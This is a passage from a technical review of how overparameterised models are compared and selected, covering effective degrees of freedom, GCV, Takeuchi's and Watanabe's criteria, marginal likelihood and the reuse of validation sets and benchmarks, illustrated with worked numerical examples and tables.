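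In all three experiments, the count at new inputs rose up to the point of change and then fell. Plotting test error against the count instead of the number of parameters moved the models from the second descent back among the smaller models and made the curves U-shaped. Two other image datasets gave the same result.

This is good evidence that the raw number of parameters was the wrong horizontal axis. It is weaker evidence that the effective parameter count measures variance in trees and boosting because, as Curth and colleagues acknowledge, the weights in those methods depend on the outcomes. The study also left out neural networks.

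### Converting optimism into degrees of freedom

Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, had started from the optimism instead. For an interpolating linear smoother, the part of the random-input optimism that comes from noise is σ²(1 + W). The new outcome contributes σ², the prediction contributes σ²W, and there is no training error to subtract. Setting this equal to the classical formula 2σ²df/n gives

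df = n(1 + W)/2

With a single input, an analyst could interpolate by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. A prediction a fraction z of the way from one point to the next weights their outcomes by 1 − z and z. The squares of these weights add up to 2/3 on average, so W = 2/3 and df is 0.83n. Using the nearest point's outcome as the prediction gives W = 1 and df = n. For splines through 21 equally spaced points, Luan and colleagues found that df rose from 0.83n for straight lines to 1.6n for degree 11.

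They also plotted the double descent of a simulated regression, with 20 observations (n) and up to 100 inputs (p), against this measure. The plot has two U-shaped curves over a similar range, one for p < n and one for p > n, so two models with the same degrees of freedom can have different errors.

Patil and colleagues use a definition that works for any prediction method. They match the method to a reference model, which is correctly specified least squares with d normally distributed inputs. A method's random-input degrees of freedom are the value of d at which the reference model has the same optimism:

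optimism/σ² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

Since the right-hand side grows without limit as d approaches n − 1, the answer always lies between 0 and n − 1. If x is the optimism divided by σ², the solution for large n is

d/n ≈ 1 + x/2 − √(1 + x²/4)

The definition has two versions. Emergent degrees of freedom use the optimism on the actual data, which includes any error from failing to capture the true function. Intrinsic degrees of freedom use the optimism when the same method is trained and tested on pure noise. For an interpolating linear smoother with an intrinsic optimism of 1.5σ², the formula gives 1 + 0.75 − 1.25 = 0.5, so the model has about n/2 intrinsic degrees of freedom. One example is minimum-norm least squares with 100 observations and 300 independent normal inputs. It has 300 coefficients and fits every outcome exactly, but its optimism on pure noise is about the same as that of an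 ordinary regression with 50 coefficients.

The next table compares the measures for 100 observations and independent normal inputs.

| Inputs | Classical df | Squared-weight count | Luan's df | Intrinsic df |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 80 | 80 | 421 | 251 | 80 |
| 120 | 100 | 526 | 313 | 84 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 56 | 41 |

For interpolating linear smoothers, the measures in the last three columns increase with W and depend on nothing else about the model, so they always rank such models identically. Their values are largely a matter of convention. With enough inputs, the squared-weight count can fall close to zero, but Luan's measure cannot fall below n/2, and the intrinsic degrees of freedom cannot fall below about 0.38n.

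Patil and colleagues also computed both of their versions of degrees of freedom for random forests, a nonlinear method, using 2,000 simulated observations. Once a single tree fit the training data exactly, adding more trees lowered both versions and the prediction error. But fewer degrees of freedom do not always mean better predictions. In another simulation, the best ridge regression predicted better than the best nearest-neighbour model but had many more emergent degrees of freedom.

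### Choosing a model with the new counts

For a linear smoother, an analyst can calculate W from the training inputs and a sample of new inputs without knowing the new outcomes. In many applications, inputs are plentiful but outcomes are expensive to obtain, so a criterion based on W would be attractive.

Curth and colleagues trained boosting models with various tree sizes and learning rates until the training error was almost zero. The model with the lowest effective parameter count also had the lowest test error. It did about as well as the best non-interpolating model, which they had picked using the test labels. They called this evidence anecdotal and suggested further study.

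The approach is limited because W describes only the variance, not the bias. Suppose the true function is linear, contributes a variance of 4 to the outcome and depends only on inputs that every candidate includes. The noise variance is 1, and the analyst adds useless inputs to a minimum-norm regression with n = 100 observations, for a total of p inputs. The average squared bias at new inputs is 4(1 − n/p), because the data determine the true coefficients in only n of p directions.

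| Inputs | Squared-weight count | Squared bias | Variance | Random-input error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 526 | 0.67 | 5.26 | 6.93 |
| 200 | 101 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 4.01 |
| 300 | 50 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 4.17 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 4.71 |

The error is lowest at about 200 inputs, but the count keeps falling as more are added. An analyst who minimised the count would keep adding useless inputs until the model predicted almost zero everywhere, which gives an error of 5. In Curth's experiments, extra trees and surplus features did not increase the bias in this way, which may be why the count worked there.

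Luan and colleagues accept that the bias depends on the unknown function, and they estimate that bias from leave-one-out residuals. Their criterion is the leave-one-out error plus a correction based on W, the noise variance and the covariance of the inputs. In simulations with 50 observations and up to 120 inputs, the criterion varied much less than leave-one-out error near p = n, and it chose a number of inputs closer to the best one than leave-one-out or five-fold cross-validation did.

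They also used it to predict cancer death rates in American counties from up to 22 variables. The figures show how far, on average, the selected model's error exceeded the best model's.

| Training counties | Luan's criterion | Five-fold | Leave-one-out | Cp | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17% | 29% | 35% | 47% | 30% |
| 150 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 4.5% |

The criterion's advantage with 40 counties is substantial, but it depended on estimates of the noise variance and the covariance of the inputs, which Luan and colleagues computed from 598 other counties with known death rates. An analyst who had those counties would do better to train on them. The real data also always had more observations than variables, so they did not test the criterion on interpolating models.

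Patil and colleagues' definition includes the bias, but using it to select a model would be circular. To estimate the emergent degrees of freedom, they first estimate the random-input error, usually by cross-validation, then subtract the training error, divide by an estimate of σ² and solve for d. Putting this d back into a penalised criterion would only return the cross-validation error, as with Zhou and Landsittel's p̂.

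An interpolating model has zero training error, so its optimism equals its prediction error, and its emergent degrees of freedom are just the prediction error on a different scale. Patil and colleagues explicitly offer the measure as a way to interpret and compare models whose error is already known. For that purpose, the mapping of a model with 300 parameters to one with 50 is informative.

### GCV with more parameters than observations

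GCV can rank interpolating models using only the training data, without an estimate of the noise variance. It can't be computed directly at interpolation, because its numerator, RSS/n, and its denominator, (1 − df/n)², are both zero. Instead, we can compute it for ridge regression and take the limit as λ shrinks to zero.

Let K = XXᵀ, the n-by-n matrix of products between the training inputs. The ridge residuals are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and 1 − df/n is (λ/n) trace[(K + λI)⁻¹]. The factor λ² therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator of GCV and cancels:

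GCV = n × yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y / (trace[(K + λI)⁻¹])²

This expression remains finite at λ = 0 if K is invertible. The training residuals vanish in the limit, but their ratio to 1 − df/n is still informative about the error at new inputs. The matrix formulas of Luan and colleagues imply that the leave-one-out error for observation i also has a limit, equal to the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹.

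In the example with a signal variance of 4, dividing the average numerator by the square of the average trace gives a GCV of about 7.3 for 120 inputs, where the true error is 6.9. For 200, 300 and 1,000 inputs, it gives about 4.0, 4.2 and 4.7, which match the true errors to one decimal place. Because GCV uses the training outcomes, it accounts for bias as well as variance, which W alone cannot do. GCV is least accurate near the peak. A GCV score from a single sample of 100 observations would vary by much more than the 0.2 difference between the models with 200 and 300 inputs.

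In 2021, Patil, Tibshirani and two other researchers reported that GCV for ridge regression matches the random-input error exactly in the limit as n and p grow in proportion. Pierre Bellec's 2023 work covers least squares with other convex penalties, such as the lasso. Results of this kind usually assume that the inputs are linear mixtures of many independent variables. No observation then has unusual leverage, so GCV loses little by replacing the individual leverages with their average. When a few observations are extreme, leave-one-out is safer, and for ridge regression it also needs only one fit.

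Kernel regression extends the method to features that the analyst does not have to list. The analyst supplies a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and K becomes the matrix of similarities between the training inputs. The formula for GCV stays the same, even if the similarity function corresponds to infinitely many features.

In 2022, Alexander Wei, Wei Hu and Jacob Steinhardt tested GCV in this setting, using kernels built from large neural networks such as ResNet-50 and image datasets such as CIFAR-100. GCV accurately predicted the error on new images, while most theoretical formulas failed to reproduce even the general patterns in that error. They also proved that GCV converges to the true error whenever K satisfies a local random matrix law, which roughly means that the fine structure of K behaves as it would for random inputs.

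These kernels came from real networks, but the predictor was still linear in the outcomes. Training a network changes its features in response to the outcomes, so the predictions are no longer a fixed matrix times y, and GCV can't be computed without the trace of that matrix. GCV can still be applied to a ridge regression on the features of a network trained on other data. If the network was trained on the same labelled observations, GCV would tend to be too low, just as cross-validation is when the analyst chooses the predictors before splitting the data.

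## Penalties computed from curvature or from a posterior distribution

Unlike GCV, Takeuchi's criterion and its Bayesian relatives apply to networks that learn their own features. Takeuchi's penalty uses the curvature and gradients of the loss at the trained weights. The Bayesian criteria use a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given the data. Takeuchi's penalty has closely followed the optimism of some networks, but the researchers used held-out labels to compute it in those tests.

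### Computing Takeuchi's penalty

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, Takeuchi's estimate of the optimism per observation is tr(H⁻¹C)/n, where H describes the curvature of the loss and C describes how much its gradient varies between observations.

Both matrices are p × p. ResNet-8, a small image classifier, has about 4.9 million parameters, so H has 24 trillion entries. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for the exact calculation at about 200 TB. At the same precision, H for the 134-million-parameter network in the CIFAR-10 example would take about 140,000 TB.

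Inverting H is also unstable, because most of its eigenvalues are close to zero for a network, and small errors in them become large errors in the inverse. Suppose a correct model has three parameters with curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001. Because the model is correct, C equals H and the penalty is 3. The next table shows the effect of estimating the smallest curvature as 0.0001 and everything else exactly.

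| Method | Correct curvatures | Smallest one misestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Damping, λ = 0.0001 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Damping, λ = 0.01 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Dropping curvatures below 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of traces | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of H before inverting it. Strong damping gives a stable answer but hardly counts the flat directions. A cut-off discards them completely. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, dropped every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. They found that a lower cut-off sometimes gave very noisy estimates and a higher one made the penalty much too small. The analyst's choice of λ or cut-off therefore partly determines the result.

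A diagonal approximation keeps only the p diagonal entries of each matrix and adds up their ratios. This solves the memory problem but ignores redundancy between parameters. If a model predicts (a + b)x, only the sum a + b matters, so the correct penalty is 1, but the diagonal approximation gives 2. For any correct model, C equals H, so every ratio is 1 and the approximation gives the parameter count, however redundant the parameters are.

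The ratio of traces, tr(C)/tr(H), takes even less computation and needs no inverse. For a correct model it is 1 whatever the value of p, so it does not measure the size of the penalty. It may still rank models correctly if C is roughly a multiple of H and the multiple differs between models.

Analysts can also replace H with the Fisher information matrix F, which is what C would be if the outcomes came from the model's own predicted probabilities. For classifiers with the usual log loss and piecewise-linear units, F and H have the same diagonal, so their traces are equal. The entries linking weights in different layers generally differ, although Naganuma and colleagues treat the whole matrices as equal. Computing the ratio of traces with F took about 11 seconds for the 134-million-parameter network on a single graphics processor.

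### Why the choice of data matters

In Takeuchi's theory, H and C are averages over the whole population. Averages over the training data are close enough to these for a small model, but they can be badly wrong for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly.

Suppose a two-class network always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the network's log-odds has magnitude 0.01 when the network is right and 0.99 when it is wrong. The second derivative is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, in both cases. If the network gets every training example right, the average squared gradient divided by the curvature is 0.0001/0.0099, or about 0.01. If it gets 10% of new examples wrong, the same ratio on new examples is about 9.9. A penalty computed from the training data is therefore about a thousand times too small. If the network were wrong 1% of the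 time, as its probabilities imply, the ratio would be 1.

The ratio is high on new data because the network is overconfident there, but the analyst needs new labels to discover this. An analyst who has those labels can instead average the loss over them, which takes no derivatives. In this example the average loss is 0.47 on the new data and 0.01 on the training data.

### First tests on small networks

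Thomas and colleagues saw their study as the first experimental test of Takeuchi's criterion on deep networks. To keep the matrices small enough to compute exactly, they converted three sets of images to greyscale and shrank them to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained logistic regressions, networks with one or two hidden layers, and small convolutional networks on 5,000 to 50,000 images, varying the learning rate and batch size. The standard network with one hidden layer had 70 units in that layer and about 4,200 parameters.

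The penalty closely matched the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) across all these models. The trace of H alone was much more weakly related to the gap. Replacing H with F made almost no difference, but the ratio of traces tended to overestimate small gaps.

In a separate experiment, they trained one-layer networks on 2,000 photographs of house numbers. They varied the number of hidden units from 8 to 100 and, with 70 units, varied the share of randomly replaced labels from none to all. Takeuchi's penalty followed the gap more closely than AIC's did. Randomizing labels doesn't change AIC's penalty, because the number of parameters stays the same.

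These results support the theory, since curvature and gradient variance together predicted the gap in models with many nearly flat directions. But they do not show that the penalty can replace held-out data, because Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test data. In the house-number experiment, they used 5,000 labelled test images to assess networks trained on 2,000 images.

### The neural tangent kernel regime

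Naganuma and colleagues extended the tests to larger networks and proposed a condition under which the criterion should work. If a network is wide enough, and its starting weights and learning rate are suitably scaled, it can fit the data while each weight moves only slightly. Its predictions then stay close to a linear approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x)ᵀ(w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the vector of starting weights, w is the vector of trained weights, and g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights at the start. Training amounts to linear regression on the fixed features g(x). The products g(x)ᵀg(x′) for pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel. A network is in the neural tangent kernel regime if its kernel stays nearly constant during training, and outside this regime training changes the features.

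Naganuma and colleagues argue that this regime restores the conditions behind Takeuchi's criterion, namely a single solution, approximately normal estimates and an invertible H. Their argument for invertibility is weak because they infer that F is invertible from the claim that it has the same eigenvalues as the kernel matrix, when the two matrices share only their non-zero eigenvalues. Their largest network had 134 million parameters and was trained on 40,000 images in ten classes. F computed from those images can have at most 400,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so more than 99% of the directions are flat. The evidence for the criterion in this regime is therefore mainly experimental.

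They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four image datasets, and used the number of parameters per training image as a rough guide to how close each network was to the regime. The next table gives some of the correlations between the ratio of traces and the generalisation gap. Each row compares networks with the same architecture and data but different training settings, such as the learning rate.

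| Network | Images | Parameters per image | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Shrunken digits | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| 3 layers | Shrunken digits | 0.02 | −0.77 | −0.63 |
| 6 layers | Digits | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The correlations were high for the networks with many parameters per image. Naganuma and colleagues say that the correlation disappears outside the regime, but for the three-layer network it was strongly negative, even when they inverted the full matrix. For the two-layer network, the approximation was part of the problem, because the rank correlation was −0.46 with the ratio of traces but 0.53 with the full inverse.

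A more controlled comparison supports the idea that the correlation depends on network size. For a three-layer network with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, the linear correlation rose from −0.35 to 0.97 as the network widened to about 14 parameters per image. Linear networks were an exception. One had a correlation of 0.90 with only 0.02 parameters per image.

Naganuma and colleagues also computed the penalty on held-out validation images. The range of training settings probably helped too. For ResNet-8, the learning rates ran from one millionth to 10, so some networks must have learned very little. Such a network has almost no gap and a ratio of traces near 1, so it is easy to tell apart from an overconfident one. The networks used neither data augmentation nor batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the signals inside a network, so the results may not carry over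 to ordinary training.

They then used the criterion to speed up a search for good training settings. The search trained many candidates briefly, dropped the worst and continued training the rest. Using Takeuchi's criterion, it kept the candidate that would have finished first; using validation loss, it kept the one that would have finished third. This was a single search with one architecture on one dataset, so the difference could easily be chance. Their formula for the criterion also adds the whole trace to the average loss, whereas the theory requires the trace divided by n. This doesn't affect the correlations, because n is the same for every network in a comparison, but it does change the ranking in a search.

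### Parameters and tokens in language models

Naganuma and colleagues suggest that the criterion should also suit large language models, which they describe as having many more parameters than training samples. But they cite a 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The study's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 0.05 parameters per token. In that range, the correlations for nonlinear networks were negative.

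Developers often use even more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Counting whole passages as observations, instead of tokens, would raise the ratio of parameters to observations, but the model makes a separate prediction for each token. Even if the ratio were high, the network's features could still change during training, as Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge.

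### WAIC and the functional variance

The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed a criterion for singular models that needs no curvature matrix. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) starts from the posterior distribution, which is proportional to a prior distribution multiplied by the likelihood. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. With E and Var for the mean and variance over the posterior,

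WAIC = −2 Σ log E[f(yᵢ | θ)] + 2V

V = Σ Var[log f(yᵢ | θ)]

The penalty V, called the functional variance, adds up how much each observation's log-likelihood varies as θ varies over the posterior. Two parameter values that give identical predictions also give identical log-likelihoods, so redundant parameters add nothing to V.

In the earlier example of fitting a mean with an assumed variance of 1, a flat prior and n observations give a normal posterior for the mean, centered on the sample mean ȳ with variance 1/n. The log-likelihood of observation i then has a posterior variance of (yᵢ − ȳ)²/n plus a negligible term. V is the sum of these variances, which is approximately the sample variance. If the true variance is 1, V is about 1, the number of parameters. If the true variance is 4, V is about 4, the same as Takeuchi's penalty. Watanabe proved in 2010 that WAIC is equivalent to Bayesian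 leave-one-out cross-validation in large samples, even for singular models.

Sampling from the posterior of a large network is difficult. In *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, Okuno and Yano (2021) proposed an approximation that takes less computation. A Langevin method repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the gradient and adds random noise, so that the weights it visits approximate draws from the posterior. The analyst records how each observation's log-likelihood varies across these weights. This needs only first derivatives, so it fits easily into ordinary network training.

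Okuno and Yano showed that the functional variance characterises the generalisation gap even when a model has more parameters than the usual theory allows. They tested the approximation on linear regressions and neural networks with more than a thousand parameters, a very small number by current standards.

A correct estimate of the gap does not always help in choosing a model. Consider Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance and more inputs than observations. If hᵢ is the leverage of observation i, its log-likelihood has a posterior variance of

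(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²hᵢ/σ² + hᵢ²/2

As the prior becomes flatter, the average prediction approaches the minimum-norm fit, which passes through every outcome. The residuals shrink to zero and the leverages rise to 1, so V approaches n/2. This is exactly the right penalty for the Bayesian prediction of new outcomes at the training inputs. But with 100 observations, V is 50 whether the model has 120 inputs or 1,000, and the first term of WAIC is also the same for both. In this limit, WAIC, like Cp, cannot rank interpolating models.

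### The learning coefficient

Watanabe also found that in a singular model, half of BIC's penalty changes from (p/2) log n to Λ log n, where Λ is the learning coefficient. This coefficient is p/2 in a regular model and usually smaller in a singular one, because the range of parameter values that fit well shrinks more slowly as n grows.

The learning coefficient Λ describes how quickly the set of acceptable parameter values shrinks as the limit on expected loss tightens. A parameter value is acceptable if its expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible. In a regular model, the loss is shaped like a bowl, so the acceptable set has a width proportional to √ε in each of p directions and a volume proportional to ε^(p/2). In a singular model, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^Λ.

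The simplest singular example is f(x) = abx, which is also what the one-unit network a tanh(bx) looks like when b is small. Suppose the true function is zero and the inputs have an average square of 1. The excess squared error is then a²b². If a and b are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the share of parameter values with an excess below ε is

√ε × (1 + log(1/√ε))

This fraction is 33% for ε = 0.01 and 5.6% for ε = 0.0001. Making ε 100 times smaller therefore shrinks the region about sixfold, compared with 100-fold in a regular model with two parameters. Apart from the logarithmic factor, the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so Λ is ½, whereas p/2 is 1. BIC's penalty is at least twice as large as it should be here.

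If a singular model contains the true distribution, the expected log loss of its Bayesian prediction exceeds the lowest possible value by about Λ/n, where Λ is the learning coefficient. V/n estimates the optimism. In a correct regular model, V averages p, which equals 2Λ, so the parameter count determines both the excess loss and the optimism. In singular models the average of V can differ from 2Λ, so an analyst cannot get an AIC penalty by doubling the learning coefficient.

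Calculating Λ exactly requires algebraic geometry and is feasible only for simple models. In 2025, Edmund Lau and four colleagues published a way to estimate a local version of it around a trained network's weights. They sample weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low training loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. After rescaling, a direction adds ½ to the estimate if the loss rises with the square of the distance, ¼ if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if it stays flat.

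They applied the method to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, as well as to image classifiers and transformer language models. This is a much larger scale than exact curvature calculations allow. The true coefficient is known for the linear networks, so the estimates can be checked against it, but the other models have no known exact value. The estimate measures a network's complexity, not its prediction error. Naganuma and colleagues list the relationship between the learning coefficient and Takeuchi's penalty as a question for future work.

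### Choosing by marginal likelihood

The averaged likelihood that BIC approximates is called the marginal likelihood, or the evidence in MacKay's terms. In 2021, Alexander Immer and four colleagues applied MacKay's approach to modern networks. They approximated the posterior by a normal distribution centered on the trained weights, using simplified curvature matrices, and used the resulting marginal likelihood to choose architectures and the strength of weight decay. They needed no validation set and could adjust some settings during training. On standard regression and image datasets, they reported better results than with cross-validation and manual tuning.

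The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data are under the prior, before any training. Sanae Lotfi and four colleagues argued in 2022 that this differs from how well the trained model predicts new data. They showed that the two can be negatively correlated, and that using the marginal likelihood to set a network's hyperparameters can cause both underfitting and overfitting.

Changing the prior can greatly change the marginal likelihood while barely changing the predictions. For example, an analyst fits a mean to 100 observations with a noise variance of 1 and a sample mean of 0.5. The prior for the mean is normal, centered at zero, with a standard deviation of either 1 or 100. The fitted means are 0.495 and 0.500, so the predictions are nearly the same. But the marginal likelihood is almost 90 times higher with the narrower prior, because the wider one puts more of its probability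 on values that fit the data poorly.

Lotfi and colleagues proposed a conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It scores only the later observations, using predictions that take account of the earlier ones. If the analyst conditions on the first 50 observations and they also average 0.5, the ratio between the two priors falls from almost 90 to about 1.004. The remedy works by making the criterion more like validation, because it scores some observations with a model fitted to others.

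In 2023, Immer and other colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to reduce the computation needed to estimate gradients of the marginal likelihood, which can be used to tune settings without a validation set. The method is most attractive when labels are scarce or there are too many settings to search by repeated training. Lotfi's objection still applies, because the result depends on whether the prior is sensible.

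### Tracking the gap and choosing a model

Many of these studies report how well a penalty correlates with the generalisation gap. An analyst choosing a model needs the one with the lowest prediction error, which is the training error plus the gap. The next table shows three hypothetical networks that classify images into ten classes.

| Network | Training loss | Gap | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
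| Untrained | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| Moderately trained | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Fully trained | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The network with the largest gap predicts best, so choosing the smallest penalty would give the worst result. Adding the penalty to the training loss solves this only if the penalty is the right size. A penalty of exactly twice the gap correlates perfectly with it, but gives the last two networks scores of 0.60 and 0.71 and selects the wrong one. This is a problem for the ratio of traces, which at best preserves the ranking of the gaps and discards their scale.

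Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested about 40 such measures on image classifiers and found that measures of sharpness, or how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, were among the best. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues then showed that a measure's reliability can depend heavily on the experimental conditions. In 2024, Michael Gastpar and three colleagues proved that when models have more parameters than there are observations, no bound computed only from training data can be tight for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Their result resembles the theorem about penalties by Kearns and colleagues.

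### The information criteria under covariate shift

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, added the penalty terms of AIC, TIC and WAIC to this kind of benchmark. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the task stays the same. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the ordinary test images, on versions with corruptions such as noise, and on sequences of gradually altered images.

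Two of the penalties were rough approximations. The TIC penalty used only the diagonals of H and C. The WAIC penalty used alternative networks generated by randomly switching off units or adding noise to the weights, which may not resemble sampling from the posterior.

The table gives a rank correlation between each measure and the gap in accuracy, averaged over groups of networks that differ in only one training or design choice. A value of 1 means the measure ranks every pair correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

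| Measure | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images | Altered sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC penalty | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| TIC penalty | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| WAIC penalty | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

None of the three penalties predicted the gap on ordinary test images. TIC's correlation with the gap averaged near zero, but it was 0.32 among networks that differed only in learning rate and −0.23 among those that differed only in weight decay. Using TIC to set the weight decay would therefore have misled an analyst more often than it helped.

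AIC's penalty could not distinguish between most of the networks, because every network in two of the three types had the same number of parameters. In the third type, where width and depth varied, larger networks tended to have smaller gaps, so AIC ranked them in the wrong order more often than not.

TIC did far worse here than in the tests by Naganuma and colleagues, probably in part because Nakai and colleagues computed their measures from the training data, where the harm from overconfidence doesn't show. They also compared networks that differed in one choice at a time, which are harder to tell apart than networks trained with very different settings, and they measured the gap in accuracy instead of loss.

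The benchmark also tested selection. Nakai and colleagues formed 26 groups of candidate networks and used each measure to pick one network per group, aiming for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted or altered images. They scored each pick by its regret, which is 0 for the best candidate in the group and 1 for the worst.

| Selection rule | Average regret | Picks in the best fifth |
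|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by distance from starting weights | 0.132 | 58% |
| TIC penalty | 0.175 | 46% |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 | 58% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 20% |
| Validation loss | 0.435 | 23% |

The network with the smallest gap is not necessarily the most accurate, as Nakai and colleagues acknowledge. But their test included only networks with an average training loss of at most 0.01. Each misclassified image adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the total loss, so these networks misclassified at most 1.4% of the training images. Because their training accuracies were almost equal, the network with the smallest gap was also nearly the most accurate.

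TIC's penalty therefore did about as well as validation accuracy without using any validation labels, although it picked a network in the best fifth less often. Regret averaged 0.242 across the three information criteria, which implies an average of about 0.28 for AIC and WAIC. The comparison is the most favourable evidence for a curvature penalty as a selection rule, but it put validation accuracy at a disadvantage because the validation images were clean and the target images were not.

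## What limits selection by validation error today

Selecting by validation error requires no theory of the model, but the validation data must resemble the cases the model will later be used on, and must not have shaped the candidate models. When researchers reuse one validation set for years, or let an AI agent query it hundreds of times, the data can begin to shape the candidates. In practice, this reuse has done much less harm than theory allows, and less than small samples and changes in the data have done.

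### When earlier scores guide the next candidate

With 10,000 validation examples and 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance, all the measured accuracies are probably within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones. But researchers rarely fix their candidates in advance. They use the scores to decide what to try next, which is called adaptive reuse. The later candidates then depend on the validation labels, so the 2.3-point margin no longer applies.

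*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the error can become, using classifiers that guess at random. Suppose the labels are yes or no with equal probability, and an analyst submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for the 10,000 validation examples. The measured accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. About 500 of them are above 50%, and these average 50.4%.

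The analyst then combines those 500 by majority vote. On any validation example, each has a 50.4% chance of being right, independently of the others. The share of correct votes therefore averages 50.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and exceeds one half on about 57% of the examples. This gives the combined classifier a validation accuracy of about 57%, although its true accuracy is 50%. With 10,000 random classifiers, the margin for fixed candidates would grow only to 2.5 points, but the majority vote's validation accuracy would rise to 71%.

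The bound still holds if we count every classifier the analyst could have ended up with. The final vote depends on 1,000 yes-or-no answers about which guesses scored above chance, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible classifiers. Using that number in place of 1,000 gives a margin of 19 points, which is valid but too wide to be useful. The margin narrows only if the feedback allows fewer possible sequences of answers.

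### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the best so far by a set step, η, and otherwise repeats the old best. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so most answers repeat the old best and reveal very little about the held-out data.

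With k submissions and m validation examples, the error in the reported best score is at most of order (log(km)/m)^(1/3), whatever strategy the analyst uses. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) justifies this restriction by a "leaderboard principle", which holds that a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best.

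The Ladder largely defeats the majority vote. Among 1,000 random scores, only seven or eight on average set a new record, even when no minimum improvement is required. A vote among those few classifiers would score about 52%.

Blum and Hardt also tried a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The top ten hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old best are already, in effect, using the Ladder.

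Using a penalised criterion instead would not solve the problem of adaptive reuse. The criterion does not use the validation labels, but searching over many models makes the criterion itself too optimistic, as happens with Cp after best-subset selection.

### What happened to reused benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether the scores still reflected accuracy on unseen images. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions. The table shows some of the published classifiers they tested.

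| Benchmark | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-scoring | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Highest-scoring | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error on the new sets is only about one point, so either the classifiers had overfitted the old test images or the new images were harder.

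Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing older and newer classifiers. If reuse had caused the drops, the newer classifiers should have lost more accuracy, because their designers had seen more scores. Instead the ranking barely changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the original images came with 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. They could also reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. The drops therefore came mainly from a shift in the data.

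The finding that better classifiers lost less accuracy depends partly on how the drop is measured. The best CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features classifier's error rate slightly less than doubled. The stable ranking of the classifiers is firmer evidence, and it is enough for selection.

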